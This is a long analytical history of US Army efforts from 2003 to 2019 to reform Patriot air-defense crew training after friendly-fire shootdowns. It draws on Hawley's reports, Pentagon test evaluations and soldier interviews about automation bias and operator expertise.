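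The battalion program included a sample form for tracking a crew's progress. The tactical control officer on the form is a second lieutenant, the lowest officer rank, who arrived in March 1994, and the assistant is a sergeant who arrived in April. The crew passed Table VIII on 10 September and Table XII, the highest certificate, 44 days later. These entries are probably invented, but they show that the program's designers considered it ordinary for a crew to reach the highest certificate within eight months of the lieutenant's arrival. After the same length of time in Israel, a new soldier could still have been watching from behind the operators.

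There is much less evidence about the crews who fired in 2003. No public source gives their ranks, their time on Patriot or their certification dates. Hawley says crew experience and training were cut after the 1991 war, but he gives no figures.

Hawley and colleagues also don't say how American tactical directors qualified, although one of them gave the fatal order in the F/A-18 incident. Israel chose its tactical directors from officers who had already served on battery crews and gave them six more weeks of training.

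### What the team wanted crews to learn

The US Navy had faced a similar problem after the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It spent more than a decade researching how its crews made decisions. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Navy concluded that operators needed practice in adapting to ambiguous situations and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals. Hawley's team wanted Patriot training to move in the same direction.

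They proposed building expertise in two stages. Crews would begin with drills to build routine expertise, which means performing the basics reliably when everything works as it should. They would then develop adaptive expertise, which means having enough skill to handle situations the drills did not cover.

Training would consist mostly of simulated air battles. Designers would analyze the job, list the skills it requires, and write events into the battles that require trainees to use those skills. For example, to train operators to recognize a friendly jet that the computer has labeled as an anti-radiation missile, a designer would write a battle in which a jet without a working friend-or-foe reply descends towards the battery. The evaluator would record whether the crew checked the track's history or called the battalion before firing, and the crew would have to meet a standard for how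 often and how quickly it gets this right.

The whole method depends on the first step, analyzing the job, which Hawley and colleagues thought the Army usually did badly. Because a full analysis is slow and expensive, training developers were often tempted to update an old task list instead. This was especially risky for Patriot, since the Army had designed the system to fight aircraft and now used it mainly against ballistic missiles. An old list might describe the switches correctly but omit the work of supervising an automated engagement.

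Feedback would come from a coach who had recently done the job well. The team writes that in a good review after an exercise, trainees learn why a decision was right or wrong as well as whether it was. In the Tornado example, telling a crew "you shot down a friendly aircraft" would teach it less than discussing which evidence it had, where that evidence came from and what it could have asked for. The staffing problem makes this proposal hard to carry out, because an organization that moves people on before they master the job has few people who can coach others in it.

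The team also wanted the Army to judge crews on the whole job. Checks on single tasks would remain useful early on, but to be certified, crews would have to succeed in benchmark battles of known difficulty, with the same standard in every school and unit. Courses would last until trainees reached the standard instead of ending on a fixed date. Open-ended courses would make it harder to produce a set number of certified crews on schedule, and Hawley and colleagues doubted whether the Army's personnel system could accommodate them.

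### Teaching operators when to doubt the machine

Operators would also need to know where the automation fails. Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can work with imperfect automation if they are told in advance what kinds of errors it makes and why. They also cite studies that recommend "situation-specific trust", in which an operator relies on the system where it has a good record and looks more closely where it does not. A Patriot operator might accept a ballistic missile label on a track rising from enemy territory but question a missile label on a track that follows the usual route back to a friendly air base.

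Someone has to find the system's weak spots before operators can be warned about them. The team called on developers and users to be "brutally honest" about reliability, to test the system up to and beyond its performance limits, and to find out why it failed there. The team was not sure the approach would work, because even well-prepared operators might not be able to make such fine distinctions, and it asked for more research.

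Another open question was whether trainees should first learn to run an air battle with less help from the computer. On older systems, operators built their skill gradually, moving from simple situations to harder ones, but automation can remove the easy steps. Klein argues that it can also hide the raw information from which beginners would learn to recognize patterns, and teach people to wait passively for the machine's answer. If this is right, hours spent on Patriot consoles in automatic mode may do little to prepare an operator to overrule the system. Hawley and colleagues found the research suggestive but left the question to be settled by experiment.

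### Why replaying 2003 would not be enough

Hawley and Mares warned that the next war will produce different errors from those behind the shootdowns. The obvious response, adding a descending Tornado and a false ballistic missile track to the simulator, would therefore not be enough.

Rasmussen observed that an abnormal event gradually becomes routine once it enters a training program, and trainees learn to treat it as an isolated fault with a known answer. The team estimated that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognize it and begin to "game" it. A crew that has seen the Tornado scenario four times may learn to hold fire by rote whenever a lone anti-radiation missile appears at 18,000 feet, which could get the crew killed if the missile is real.

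Trainees may also assume that the surprises they have seen are the only ones possible. A crew that has handled six kinds of false track in training might become more confident that a seventh kind is real.

The proportion of false tracks in training matters as well as their variety. Crews will learn to hesitate if half the missile labels are false, and to trust every label if almost none are. In a large attack, hesitation leads to deaths on the ground. Hawley and Mares describe the aim as a fine line between "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust", but they do not say what mixture of true and false tracks would achieve it. The right mixture probably changes from war to war, as the share of false labels does.

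The team recommends changing the scenarios continually and teaching crews to routinely notice when a situation no longer fits what they expect. The team borrows the idea of "mindfulness" from Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who studied organizations that rarely have serious accidents, such as air traffic control centers and nuclear submarines. People in these organizations treat a near miss as evidence that something is wrong with the system. One air traffic manager told the team that 99.9 percent reliability would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day. The Army had shown little of this attitude after the reported near misses of 1991.

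### Intact crews and specialist careers

Hawley and Mares thought that adaptive skill develops best in crews that stay together, where members know who is watching what and can cover for one another. The Army usually moves soldiers between posts, which breaks up these crews, so the team looked to aviation for a substitute. Crew resource management trains people to share information, divide work and speak up about problems. A 1995 Army study of attack helicopter crews found that such training produced results equivalent to keeping the same crews together. Helicopter crews fly far more often than Patriot crews fight, so the finding may not apply to Patriot. If it did, the Army could get some of the benefit of stable crews while still moving soldiers between posts.

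Hawley and colleagues' most ambitious proposal was a specialist career track for Patriot operators, similar to the one for warrant officers in Army aviation. They considered the operators' job no less demanding than flying. Army aviation relies heavily on warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. Warrant officers can spend their whole careers flying, while commissioned pilots eventually move into staff work and command. A similar track for Patriot would keep experienced people near the consoles and, in time, supply the coaches that the rest of the plan required.

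It would also mean the air defense branch had to stop treating control of the air battle as a temporary job for lieutenants. The team expected motivation to be an obstacle even with enough time and better courses, because deep expertise takes years of study and the Army cannot order soldiers to want that. They cautioned that although most crews could become adaptive, most of them probably would not.

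## The first test of the remedies and the Army's response, 2005 to 2007

The Army kept the Patriot Vigilance project going after Major General Vane left Fort Bliss. A second year of work had already produced the two reports on "what right looks like". In late summer 2005 the team briefed Vane's successor, Robert Lennox, then a brigadier general. Lennox asked for at least one more year, partly at the urging of the Army's requirements manager for Patriot. He gave the team more practical tasks, which were to help the air defense branch carry out some of the recommendations and to evaluate how soldiers performed in a large test of new Patriot software.

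These two jobs conflicted somewhat because the team would be judging changes that resembled its own advice. Most of the public evidence on how the crews performed in that test comes from Hawley's September 2007 review. The one outside check comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who reports on weapons tests separately from the Army and described the same test in reports for fiscal years 2006 and 2007, both titled *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*.

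### The new software and the fire coordination center

The software was Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), which the Army developed to correct many of the faults exposed in 2003. The Army widened the test to include changes in who makes firing decisions, in line with the team's recommendation on human control. This departed from the old pattern of looking only for technical fixes.

The main change was a fire coordination center inside the battalion command post. Hawley compares it to the combat information center on a Navy Aegis cruiser, where a team combines reports from the ship's sensors and other units. If the center worked, it would replace the battery and battalion vans as Patriot's "trigger-puller". Hawley writes that the branch was implicitly accepting that "two people inside a van" could no longer do the job.

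The Army wanted the center to give decision makers a fuller picture of the air battle. The center might have helped in the F/A-18 shootdown. According to CNA, a radar plane had already identified the jets as friendly, but the operator was not following that information. A larger team could assign someone to monitor it. The center would probably have helped less in the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew could reach its battalion only through a relay at another battery.

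The Tornado case suggests a weakness in the concept. Moving the firing decision up to the battalion makes Patriot depend more on the links between the battalion and its batteries. If a link fails, a battery must either hold its fire or leave the decision to the two people in its van, who would have less practice at deciding alone.

Hawley thought the center still had to prove that it improved the picture enough to make firing decisions more accurate, and that it could do so in time. These goals are in tension because consulting more people brings in more information but takes seconds that a battalion facing a ballistic missile may not have.

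### What the test could recreate

The Army ran the test in several parts between August and November 2006. It began at Fort Bliss with a simulator that fed artificial targets to real Patriot equipment. In September, testers in Colorado checked how well Patriot exchanged information with other air defense systems. In October and November, the Army fired interceptors at two ballistic missile targets and a cruise missile target and hit all three. Also in November, soldiers operated Patriot continuously on a range at Fort Bliss. The Army used the simulator again in January and February 2007 to recheck the software.

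The Army had only one such simulator, which DOT&E's 2006 report identifies as a serious limit on these results. The Army could test only one battery at a time and could not properly evaluate a whole battalion. The fire coordination center was intended for the battalion level, where its hardest job would be handling reports from several batteries at once. Neither DOT&E report mentions the center, and Hawley does not evaluate it. His review, written after the test, still lists it among the changes "in the offing".

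The test also reproduced the crowded skies of 2003 poorly. In fiscal 2005, DOT&E had recommended that the Army test Patriot during joint and coalition exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, and in 2007 it listed that recommendation as unresolved. It also asked the Army to upgrade the simulators to model friend-or-foe equipment. This suggests the simulators could not properly present the situation behind the Tornado shootdown, in which a friendly aircraft sends no reply.

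The Army also had not yet carried out a required flight test against a realistic anti-radiation missile target, because a suitable target had gone to a higher-priority project. DOT&E wanted the test to establish whether Patriot could defend itself against such missiles. Patriot's computer had misclassified the Tornado as one in 2003.

### A test unit that was not ready

The soldiers who would take part began preparing in the fall of 2005. They first took the Army's course for units receiving new equipment, then trained together as crews until the summer of 2006. Hawley's team watched this preparation and became alarmed. The unit was completing its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews were not meeting the events' performance goals.

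The unit preparing to test a remedy for the shootdowns was repeating many of the faults that the team had described in its March 2006 training report. Standards were too low, and some teaching methods did not suit the work. Reviews after exercises gave soldiers too little useful feedback. The unit also devoted too little of its effort to air battle operations, the main subject of the test. Hawley's review includes no scores from this period, so it does not show how far short the crews fell.

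During the test, Hawley saw a great deal of "re-scripting", in which test planners limit or rewrite events because the participants cannot handle the original ones. Hawley does not describe the actual changes, but planners might, for example, remove a second group of aircraft from a simulated battle or tell a crew in advance when a raid will begin. Re-scripting lets a test continue, which has some value when a range and its equipment are available for only a few weeks. But it also removes the difficulty that the test was supposed to measure, and it is the opposite of the Defense Science Board's advice to confront crews with surprises.

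### Why unprepared crews make a test hard to read

When a crew makes a mistake with new equipment, the cause may be the equipment, the crew's lack of skill, or both. If these two possible causes vary together, analysts cannot separate their effects using the data, a problem statisticians call confounding. The following table gives invented figures for how often crews might catch a false missile label.

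| | Old arrangement | With the fire coordination center |
|---|---|---|
| Well-prepared crews | 50% | 80% |
| Poorly prepared crews | 30% | 30% |

In this example, the center greatly helps skilled crews but does nothing for unskilled ones. Testers who saw only poorly prepared crews use the center would record 30 percent, the same figure they would get if it helped no one. To tell the difference, they would need to test well-prepared crews, and preferably compare the center with the old arrangement.

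Hawley had worked on this problem long before PDB-6. In 1990 he and a colleague reviewed a sample of operational tests and concluded that one of the most frequent reasons for failure was that participants were poorly prepared. They counted a test as a failure if its data could not answer the questions it was supposed to settle. In his 2007 review, Hawley borrows the term "hollow test" from Congress's auditors to describe a test that meets the requirement to hold one but adds little knowledge about the equipment. He adds that no later statistical analysis can repair such a test.

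DOT&E's 2007 report contains a small example of the same difficulty. The test unit took longer than allowed both to set up the equipment and to pack it up to move. These are drill tasks of the kind that Army training was supposed to teach well. DOT&E does not say whether the soldiers were slow or the equipment was awkward, which would call for different remedies.

There is a reasonable argument for testing with an ordinary, imperfectly trained unit. If the Army intends to give the equipment to such units, their results are a fair forecast of performance in the field, and specially prepared crews would produce results that are too favorable. By that reasoning, the PDB-6 test still gave useful evidence about how the new software worked with existing training, even if it could not show what the software or the center might achieve with better crews.

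### Fratricides in the test

Hawley's most serious finding is that fratricides, and conditions likely to cause them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test and similar to those of 2003. Nobody was in danger, because the Army fired live missiles only at targets. Poor training limited the test's value, but these errors are still evidence about the unit. They indicate that a crew with new software and the usual training could still shoot at its own side.

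The conditions he lists are dropped tracks, incorrectly matched tracks, and lost network connections. After dropping a track, the system may pick up the same aircraft as a new object without its earlier history, one of the few things a crew can use to question a label. Incorrect matching can leave a radar plane's friendly identification attached to the wrong track, or to none. A lost connection cuts off advice from outside the van, as happened to the Tornado battery. The first two are largely equipment faults, so the crews again faced machine errors that they would have to notice themselves.

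Hawley does not say how many fratricides or engagements there were, or compare the results with those of the earlier software. So PDB-6 may have reduced the error rate considerably and still produced more errors than he thought acceptable. If planners made the simulated battles easier for unprepared crews, the errors he saw might also understate how often such crews would fail in harder battles.

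DOT&E does not mention fratricides, but it calls Patriot's performance against aircraft and cruise missiles "mixed". It also found that Patriot worked with other systems much better than in 2002, although some problems remained. Hawley's review omits this improvement, which was progress on a cause of the 2003 shootdowns. Both accounts can be correct, since better connections may still fail when they are needed.

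The sources agree more closely on the demands that the software placed on its operators. DOT&E reported that PDB-6 increased the workload of some operators and that some Patriot operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley cites the same conclusion from the Army Evaluation Center, the Army's independent evaluator. DOT&E later added that training during the PDB-6 test had not adequately prepared operators for complex engagements. DOT&E's findings therefore support Hawley's central complaint about training, but the evidence for the return of fratricides is still his account alone.

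### Why the findings stalled

A conditional materiel release lets the Army issue equipment before it is fully satisfactory, on the understanding that known problems will be fixed later. Hawley writes that his team came under "enormous pressure" to support such a release for PDB-6, but he does not say who applied it. He reports that the request for release contained the usual comments that "all is well with the system" and mostly ignored the human performance problems seen in the test. No one who favored the release has given a public account of the dispute.

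They would have had a serious argument, because the software already in the field had the faults exposed in 2003. If PDB-6 corrected even some of them, holding it back until training improved would leave crews with a worse system, possibly for years. The weak point is the promise to fix the rest later. Hawley notes that the Army had not yet acted on similar problems from earlier tests and from the war itself, and there is less reason to hurry once units have the new equipment.

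Calling a problem a training issue was often the first step in putting it off, and Hawley found the same habit in older Patriot documents. The label could be accurate, since his own team thought poor training was a large part of the trouble, but under the Army's rules it also determined who had to respond.

If a crew in a test fires at a friendly aircraft because the computer has matched two tracks incorrectly, the equipment is at fault, and the program manager must produce a repair plan before release. If the computer displays the correct information and the crew fires without looking at it, the remedy belongs to the command that runs the Army's schools, the command responsible for units in the United States, or both. The evaluator for PDB-6 concluded that it had no authority to demand a plan from either command. As far as Hawley could tell, only the operations staff at Army headquarters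 could order them to produce one.

Most cases involve both kinds of fault, as in 2003. A program manager could therefore fix the equipment faults, satisfy every condition and receive approval while the crew's part of the problem remained unchanged.

An Army rule also weakened the team's position during the test by classifying soldier performance as a "supportability" issue, a matter of keeping a system going, rather than as part of how well the system performs. Hawley encountered testers who looked mainly at hardware and software and thought questionnaires would cover the operators. He considered questionnaires useful but insufficient, because operators who are new to a system "don't know what they don't know". For example, a crew that has never learned to check a track's history will not report that it lacked time to do so.

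### The researchers' criticism of their own profession

In his September 2007 review, Hawley answered the requirements manager's question about how 20 years of MANPRINT work had missed the crews' weakening control and growing need for expertise. He called these two issues "the elephants in the middle of the room." Earlier test results had begun to show some of the human problems later seen in the war and the PDB-6 test, but the specialists had not raised an alarm. Hawley, who used the word "we" throughout, concluded that the manager's implied criticism was justified.

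Hawley says he tried not to judge old work by modern standards. His best support for this is his comparison with events that specialists could have read about at the time. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident happened in 1979, before the Army had fielded Patriot, and the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988. In both cases, people struggled to understand the information from a complex system, and the professional literature discussed both at length. Hawley found no mention of either in the Patriot documents. His third example, the collapse of a $3.5 billion program to automate American air traffic control, is weaker because it happened in the 1990s, too late to have influenced the early assessments.

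Part of his explanation is how the Army set up MANPRINT in 1985 and 1986. The Army divided the subject into partly independent fields, such as equipment design, staffing numbers, training and safety, which preserved the "rice bowls", or protected territory, of the offices that already handled them. In its regulation, the Army praised combining the fields' findings but created no means of doing it. Patriot's main problem spanned design and training. More automation changed the operator's job, which then required different training, but a design specialist could approve the displays and a training specialist could approve the course without either examining that connection.

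He also blamed the contractor, the Army's developers and user representatives, and the test organizations for overlooking or playing down the same issues. Blaming so many groups may be of little help to anyone deciding what to change first. The review doesn't list the documents his team examined or say how many there were, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the work. It also leaves out his own warnings of 1992 and 1994, which bear directly on whether anyone had noticed the problems and been ignored.

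Drawing on the engineer Kim Vicente, Hawley ended by ranking the obstacles to a well-designed system, from physical matters such as size and shape up through thinking, teamwork and organization to politics. On that scale, redesigning a display is easier than changing how a branch assigns its soldiers or how commands divide their budgets. The team was finding that organizational and political obstacles were blocking the training changes it wanted. Hawley warned that human-factors specialists could not remove those obstacles themselves, but he thought they had to explain the consequences to decision makers.

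### A guide for commanders

While the larger institutions were slow to act, the team tried to reach the people who trained crews day to day. The poor preparation for the PDB-6 test had convinced the team that its 2006 training report was too theoretical. In March 2007, Hawley and Mares published a more practical guide for air defense unit commanders and the officers who planned unit training.

Hawley and Mares built the test around the 12-table certification program of the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery (5-7). The program gave new soldiers 90 days to complete the basic tables and 180 days to earn the entry-level crew certificate, and it set a 270-day limit for the highest certificate. Hawley and Mares called it an excellent structure for their ideas because it moved from simple work to harder work and tracked every soldier and crew. The choice was also practical, since commanders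 already knew the tables and a battalion could improve them without asking the Army to change its personnel rules.

The guide proposed changes to the length and quality of crew training. Hawley and Mares thought 270 days far too short, but accepted that a battalion might need certificates by fixed dates to report its readiness. They asked commanders to treat the highest certificate as a stage in training and to keep developing crews for as long as the soldiers stayed. To improve quality, each battalion would check its instructors, scenarios, standards and reviews, and would not stretch its standards to let a weak crew pass ("No rubber rulers!").

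The guide did not report a trial. The 5-7 program existed before Hawley and Mares wrote about it, and they present no evidence that the battalion adopted their changes or that its crews improved. Their sample forms name a battery in a different battalion, the 6-43. The guide may also have had limited reach, because its distribution list includes laboratories, headquarters and offices at Fort Bliss but no Patriot battalion. Hawley and Mares did receive 10 copies each, however, and could have passed them on.

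### The simulator demonstration

The other attempt did involve an operational unit. According to Hawley's 2009 article in Fires, the Army's artillery bulletin, the Air Defense Artillery School agreed that the branch needed to re-examine its training. The School also found that units lacked suitable simulators.

Patriot already had a built-in trainer that simulated air battles on the crew's own consoles. *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* by Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues (2012), a study from a research institute that works for the Pentagon, explains that this was not enough because the trainer gave no automatic feedback and did not let an instructor pause or replay a battle. A coach could not return to the moment when a particular track appeared and ask the crew why they had trusted it.

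The School chose an existing device, the Reconfigurable Tactical Operations Simulator, which the Army had used since the late 1970s for exercises and experiments but not specifically for training. It reproduces only part of a Patriot crew's work. The School and the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, tried it with teaching methods based on deliberate practice. They wanted to see whether the methods worked in a unit and whether such a device could supplement the equipment units already had.

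The laboratory published the results in August 2007 as *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery* (Hawley, 2007). Hawley wrote the 40-page report with three colleagues, and it was approved for public release. In his summary for *Fires*, Hawley reports that the device was potentially useful, the teaching method was effective for the modules they tried, and participants liked the training.

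The summary includes no scores, number of participants or comparison with crews trained in the usual way. It also leaves unclear whether the modules contained false missile labels or friendly aircraft. The participants' approval is weak evidence by Hawley's own standard, since in the same year he criticized testers for relying on what operators said about new equipment. In his September 2007 review, he described the demonstration more modestly, as a "tentative first step".

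The demonstration may have mattered more for its effect inside the branch than for its data. Hawley writes that some people in air defense strongly resisted both new training methods and simulators that did not reproduce the whole system. He doesn't give their reasons, but a fair one would be that soldiers might learn habits on a simplified device that don't work on the real consoles. The demonstration helped convince senior people that the approach was worth pursuing, and the School then planned a tabletop trainer along similar lines.

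### The Army's side

The Army described its response to the shootdowns in a December 2004 public statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. It expressed regret for the deaths and said lessons from the war had already improved Patriot's performance. The Army had added satellite radios at the battalion posts to link them to the higher headquarters that identify aircraft and authorize engagements. It had also improved how the software identified, classified and matched tracks, and had revised its tactics and procedures.

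These repairs were sensible, and DOT&E later found that systems cooperated better, which suggests that such work had some effect. But the radios addressed only part of the communications problem. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to its own battalion, and a radio at the battalion post would not have provided one.

The Army said that Patriot operators receive "extensive training in a highly realistic, joint service environment", but its statement lists no changes to training. The claim is hard to reconcile with the Army's own board of inquiry, which had condemned the standard of crew training, or with the evaluations of the PDB-6 test two years later. The statement was a short public announcement, and officials had reason to reassure allies whose aircraft would fly near Patriot again, so the wording may not reflect what the Army believed internally.

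The Army was more open with the researchers than it was in that statement. Two generals supported the project, the laboratory released reports that severely criticized the Army, and in 2006 the professional bulletins of both the air defense and field artillery branches printed an article by Hawley on the shootdowns. A field artillery officer, Lieutenant Colonel Samuel White, wrote in to support him. White thought the Army had too often given computerized command systems to very junior operators who could run the machine but could not use it to make decisions. He wanted leaders to treat such systems as "leadership enablers, not leadership substitutes". He also cautioned against the example of French artillery officers in the Second World War, who, in his reading, had concentrated on technique at the expense of the troops they were supporting.

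By early 2009, according to Fires, the branch had also decided to put experienced warrant officers back into the Patriot vans and was developing a specialist career for fire control officers. This came close to the team's most ambitious proposal. Brooks and colleagues mention a Patriot Master Gunner course from about the same time but do not link it to the shootdowns.

Other demands on the branch help explain why reform was slow. In the same issue of Fires, Major General Howard Bromberg, then chief of air defense artillery, reported that the branch was preparing to field three or four new weapon systems within four to seven years and was moving its school from Texas to Oklahoma. It also had units deployed around the world, and most of one air defense battalion was spending 15 months on detainee operations, which left those soldiers little time to work at their consoles.

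## What later evidence says about Patriot crews, 2008 to 2026

Hawley's team worked with the air defense branch for about five years after the 2004 assessment. By February 2011, when Hawley reviewed the Army's progress in Armed Forces Journal, the Army had changed its equipment more than its teaching. Patriot had the Weapon Safe control, and units could acquire stand-alone trainers to supplement the one built into their consoles. The team had also helped revise and test procedures for the "kill chain", meaning all the people and equipment, inside and outside a unit, that affect a firing decision. But the branch had done little to adopt deliberate practice, the coached method from the 2007 simulator demonstration, which the team considered the most important part of training reform, so units could still use the new trainers for unsupervised practice.

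Hawley called it a mild surprise that equipment changes meant to give operators more control also left them needing more training, because the changes altered how they were supposed to use the system.

*Human Performance Challenges for the Future Force* (Mares and Hawley, 2018), a chapter that first appeared in 2012, focuses on how growing complexity affects a system's users. Patriot had been upgraded many times since the 1980s, and its kill chain had gained more links. This complicates the team's first recommendation, on human control. Another radio link or command post may give a crew the information it needs to question a label, but the crew then has to understand one more part of the system. According to an extract quoted by Bode and Watts, the Army had repeatedly claimed that a technical fix for the misclassified tracks was close.

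### Hawley's verdict in 2017

Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, published by CNAS, a Washington research institute, on 25 January 2017, credits the Army with several changes. Perhaps the most important was accepting that "the system is not always right". Instructors now taught trainees how to query the system for evidence that would confirm or contradict a track's label. The Army had also added oversight of firing decisions to the kill chain.

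Hawley thought that much of the rest had stayed the same. Courses and unit training were not substantially longer and still fell short of what research on expertise suggests for a job this complex. Most of the new material was added to an old curriculum. Routine Army personnel practices still moved operators out of air battle jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

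This last observation is the most worrying, because it suggests that crews had learned to handle the errors of 2003 without becoming much better at recognizing new ones. Operators who know the computer can be wrong have a reason to check it, but they need the expertise that Hawley found lacking to know what to check and what the answer means. He gives no dates or numbers for these incidents, so readers cannot tell whether they had become rarer since the PDB-6 test.

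Hawley was also judging the Army by how far it had followed his own team's advice, so he had reason to notice the recommendations it had not adopted.

### The Pentagon's test reports

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wrote in its fiscal 2017 report that training "remained inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements" in tests of the PDB-8 software. It added that the same had been true in tests of three earlier releases, PDB-6, PDB-6.5 and PDB-7. The office had therefore reached the same conclusion about four releases over roughly 11 years.

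DOT&E's fiscal 2014 report, *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, attributes the delay to a lack of money to fix the training and to a decision by "management" to accept the risk to the operational test assessment. This wording refers only to the risk that poor training would affect a test result, and does not show that anyone had weighed the risk of a mistaken shot in combat.

The same report describes a similar problem with Patriot's radar, which was not reliable enough. The Army planned to replace the radar but could not do so before the test, and management again accepted the risk. The Army was therefore postponing fixes to equipment as well as training, which complicates Hawley's picture of an organization preoccupied with technology. However, the report mentions no plan for training comparable to the radar replacement.

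These reports support Hawley on training but not on every point. DOT&E does not publicly define a "complex" engagement or say what operators got wrong, so the difficulty might have been a raid by many missiles rather than a mislabeled friendly aircraft. In 2017 the office was still asking the Army to choose test units whose soldiers had a realistic range of skill, so the crews it watched may have been better or worse than typical ones.

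The Army kept working on the technical causes of the shootdowns. PDB-8 included improvements meant to reduce false tracks and identify friendly aircraft more reliably. In its fiscal 2018 report, DOT&E judged the release comparable to or better than PDB-7 in effectiveness. It also found continuing shortfalls in training and new problems in "human-systems integration", the fit between equipment and the people who use it. The details are in a classified report. Two tests relevant to the shootdowns were still outstanding in 2017: a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target and tests during exercises with many types of aircraft.

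### How soldiers ranked the problems

In a 2019 study for the Army Research Institute, Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 active-duty Patriot soldiers what most endangered their missions. None of the evidence above comes from operators.

The researchers drew up a list of eight problems from earlier studies and discussed it with staff of the Army's air defense school in October 2016. They then interviewed fifteen soldiers serving on crews, in the battery van or at the battalion post, who had an average of 2.9 years' experience with Patriot. They also interviewed eight trainers, who averaged 13.0 years, and four evaluators, who averaged 10.2 years. They interviewed two more trainers about how an air battle unfolds.

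Each soldier sorted a set of cards, one for each problem, by how much the problem could harm a mission. The soldier explained the order, then described how each problem arises, what it leads to and what training might help. The researchers also made nine observations of training and post-exercise reviews.

In the table, a score of 8 means most harmful and 1 least harmful. The standard deviation measures how much the soldiers disagreed.

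| Problem | Mean score | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 | 2–8 | 1.6 |
| Inability to combine critical information into situation awareness | 5.6 | 2–8 | 1.5 |
| Insufficient understanding of one's own role in the air battle | 5.1 | 1–8 | 2.1 |
| Attentional tunneling, or fixing on one piece of information | 4.8 | 1–8 | 2.1 |
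| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 | 1–8 | 1.8 |
| Identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 | 1–7 | 2.0 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 | 1–8 | 2.2 |
| "Double-hatting", or managing settings and firing at once | 2.8 | 1–8 | 2.0 |

Because each soldier had to rank all eight problems, the average score across the list is always 4.5. A low score means soldiers considered a problem less harmful than the others, not that they considered it harmless. The ranking also cannot show whether a problem had grown or shrunk since 2003, because all eight could have become worse without changing order.

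The soldiers disagreed more about automation bias than about any other problem. The most common score was 1, but at least one soldier gave it an 8.

Most soldiers did not consider track identification a serious difficulty as long as crews followed procedure, and those who ranked it low pointed out that no one had to identify a track alone. They expected trouble if a crew lost its main communications. The battery that shot down the Tornado was in much the same position. Some soldiers dismissed confusion about modes because their training covered it, but others thought it could lead to fratricide, as it did in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown.

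### Why automation bias ranked so low

The most hopeful explanation is that the bias had faded. Most of the soldiers said the Army had stressed the severe consequences of automation bias throughout their training, so they would not simply follow the system's recommendation when deciding whether to fire. Hawley likewise reported that instructors had begun teaching trainees to query the computer.

This evidence is still only what soldiers said about themselves. Soldiers taught throughout their training that uncritical trust is dangerous are unlikely to tell an interviewer working for the Army that they are prone to it. Hawley's report of repeated incidents in software tests also suggests that the problem had not disappeared, although he does not show that bias caused the incidents.

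Another possibility is that many operators could not see the bias in themselves. Warrant officers who specialized in air and missile defense worried about it more than other soldiers did, whatever their job at the time. The researchers suspected that soldiers who knew more about the system were more likely to understand how the bias could arise. Experienced soldiers also thought that operators might still rely too much on the system in matters other than firing. They were more aware that trust in the machine can grow as attention fades during a long shift. Shifts in a combat theater typically lasted 12 to 24 hours.

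The warrant officers may have been concerned for a different reason. Several of them trained or evaluated crews, so they regularly watched other people make mistakes. The groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison, and the researchers asked for more work before drawing a firm conclusion.

Drzymala and colleagues concluded from the interviews that ignorance of the system can itself cause automation bias. If a maintenance fault makes the radar worse at distinguishing one kind of object from another, an operator who does not know about this effect has no reason to doubt the label on the screen. The operator appears to trust the machine blindly, but out of ignorance rather than carelessness. The same applies to an operator whose briefing left out a threat that can interfere with the radar.

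This explanation fits the ranking best, since soldiers may have put the cause at the top and one of its effects near the bottom. It also fits the Tornado shootdown, in which the crew had little information they could use to question the computer. If it is right, telling operators not to trust the system will achieve little unless they also learn how and when it fails.

Knowledge of the system is unlikely to solve the problem completely, since the soldiers who warned about complacency on long shifts were experienced and knew the system well. Drzymala and colleagues did not test how much this knowledge helps operators catch false labels.

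### The training changes that the researchers proposed

The interviewers asked soldiers which single skill would most improve supervision of the system. A few soldiers gave two, which brought the total to 31 answers. Eight concerned knowledge of the system and how to apply it, and seven concerned critical or adaptive thinking. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about Patriot, particularly on deployments, when they had time and access to the equipment. They also said that learning to interpret what the system was doing took a great deal of training beyond certification. Hawley and Mares had warned commanders in 2007 not to confuse being certified with being qualified, and soldiers described the same gap a decade later.

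The researchers proposed seven changes, in no order of priority:

- Develop standard measures of supervisory skill. Evaluators often looked at outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile or avoided fratricide, and a crew can get a good outcome by luck.
- Teach operators why the system does something, including its limitations, as well as which controls to use.
- Help operators form an early mental picture of how the system, the crew and the chain of command fit together.
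- Use scenario discussions away from the consoles to practice tracing the indirect consequences of an action.
- Teach crews established methods of sharing work and information before they begin simulated air battles. Many crews were working these out by trial and error.
- Specify which data and messages contribute to situation awareness, and where they come from.
- Train operators in one another's roles before deployment, because one of them will at some point have to cover for another.

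Much of this resembles what Hawley's team had recommended since 2006, but it would be easier for the Army to adopt because none of the seven changes requires longer assignments or a different personnel system. The researchers thought that better crew methods might even shorten the time to certification. However, the changes do not stop operators from moving to other jobs before they master this one, which Hawley considered a major obstacle. The researchers did hope that better teaching would help units cope with the loss of the experienced people who usually do the coaching. They report no trial of any of the seven changes.

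The study's design limits what it can show about that obstacle. The researchers chose the eight problems, so no soldier could rank short assignments or lack of training time as the greatest danger. They had read several of Hawley's reports, so his ideas helped shape the questions. The paper does not explain how they selected the 29 soldiers. They also analyzed their observations and some past evaluation records, but the paper omits the results, which might have shown whether the soldiers' opinions matched how crews performed.

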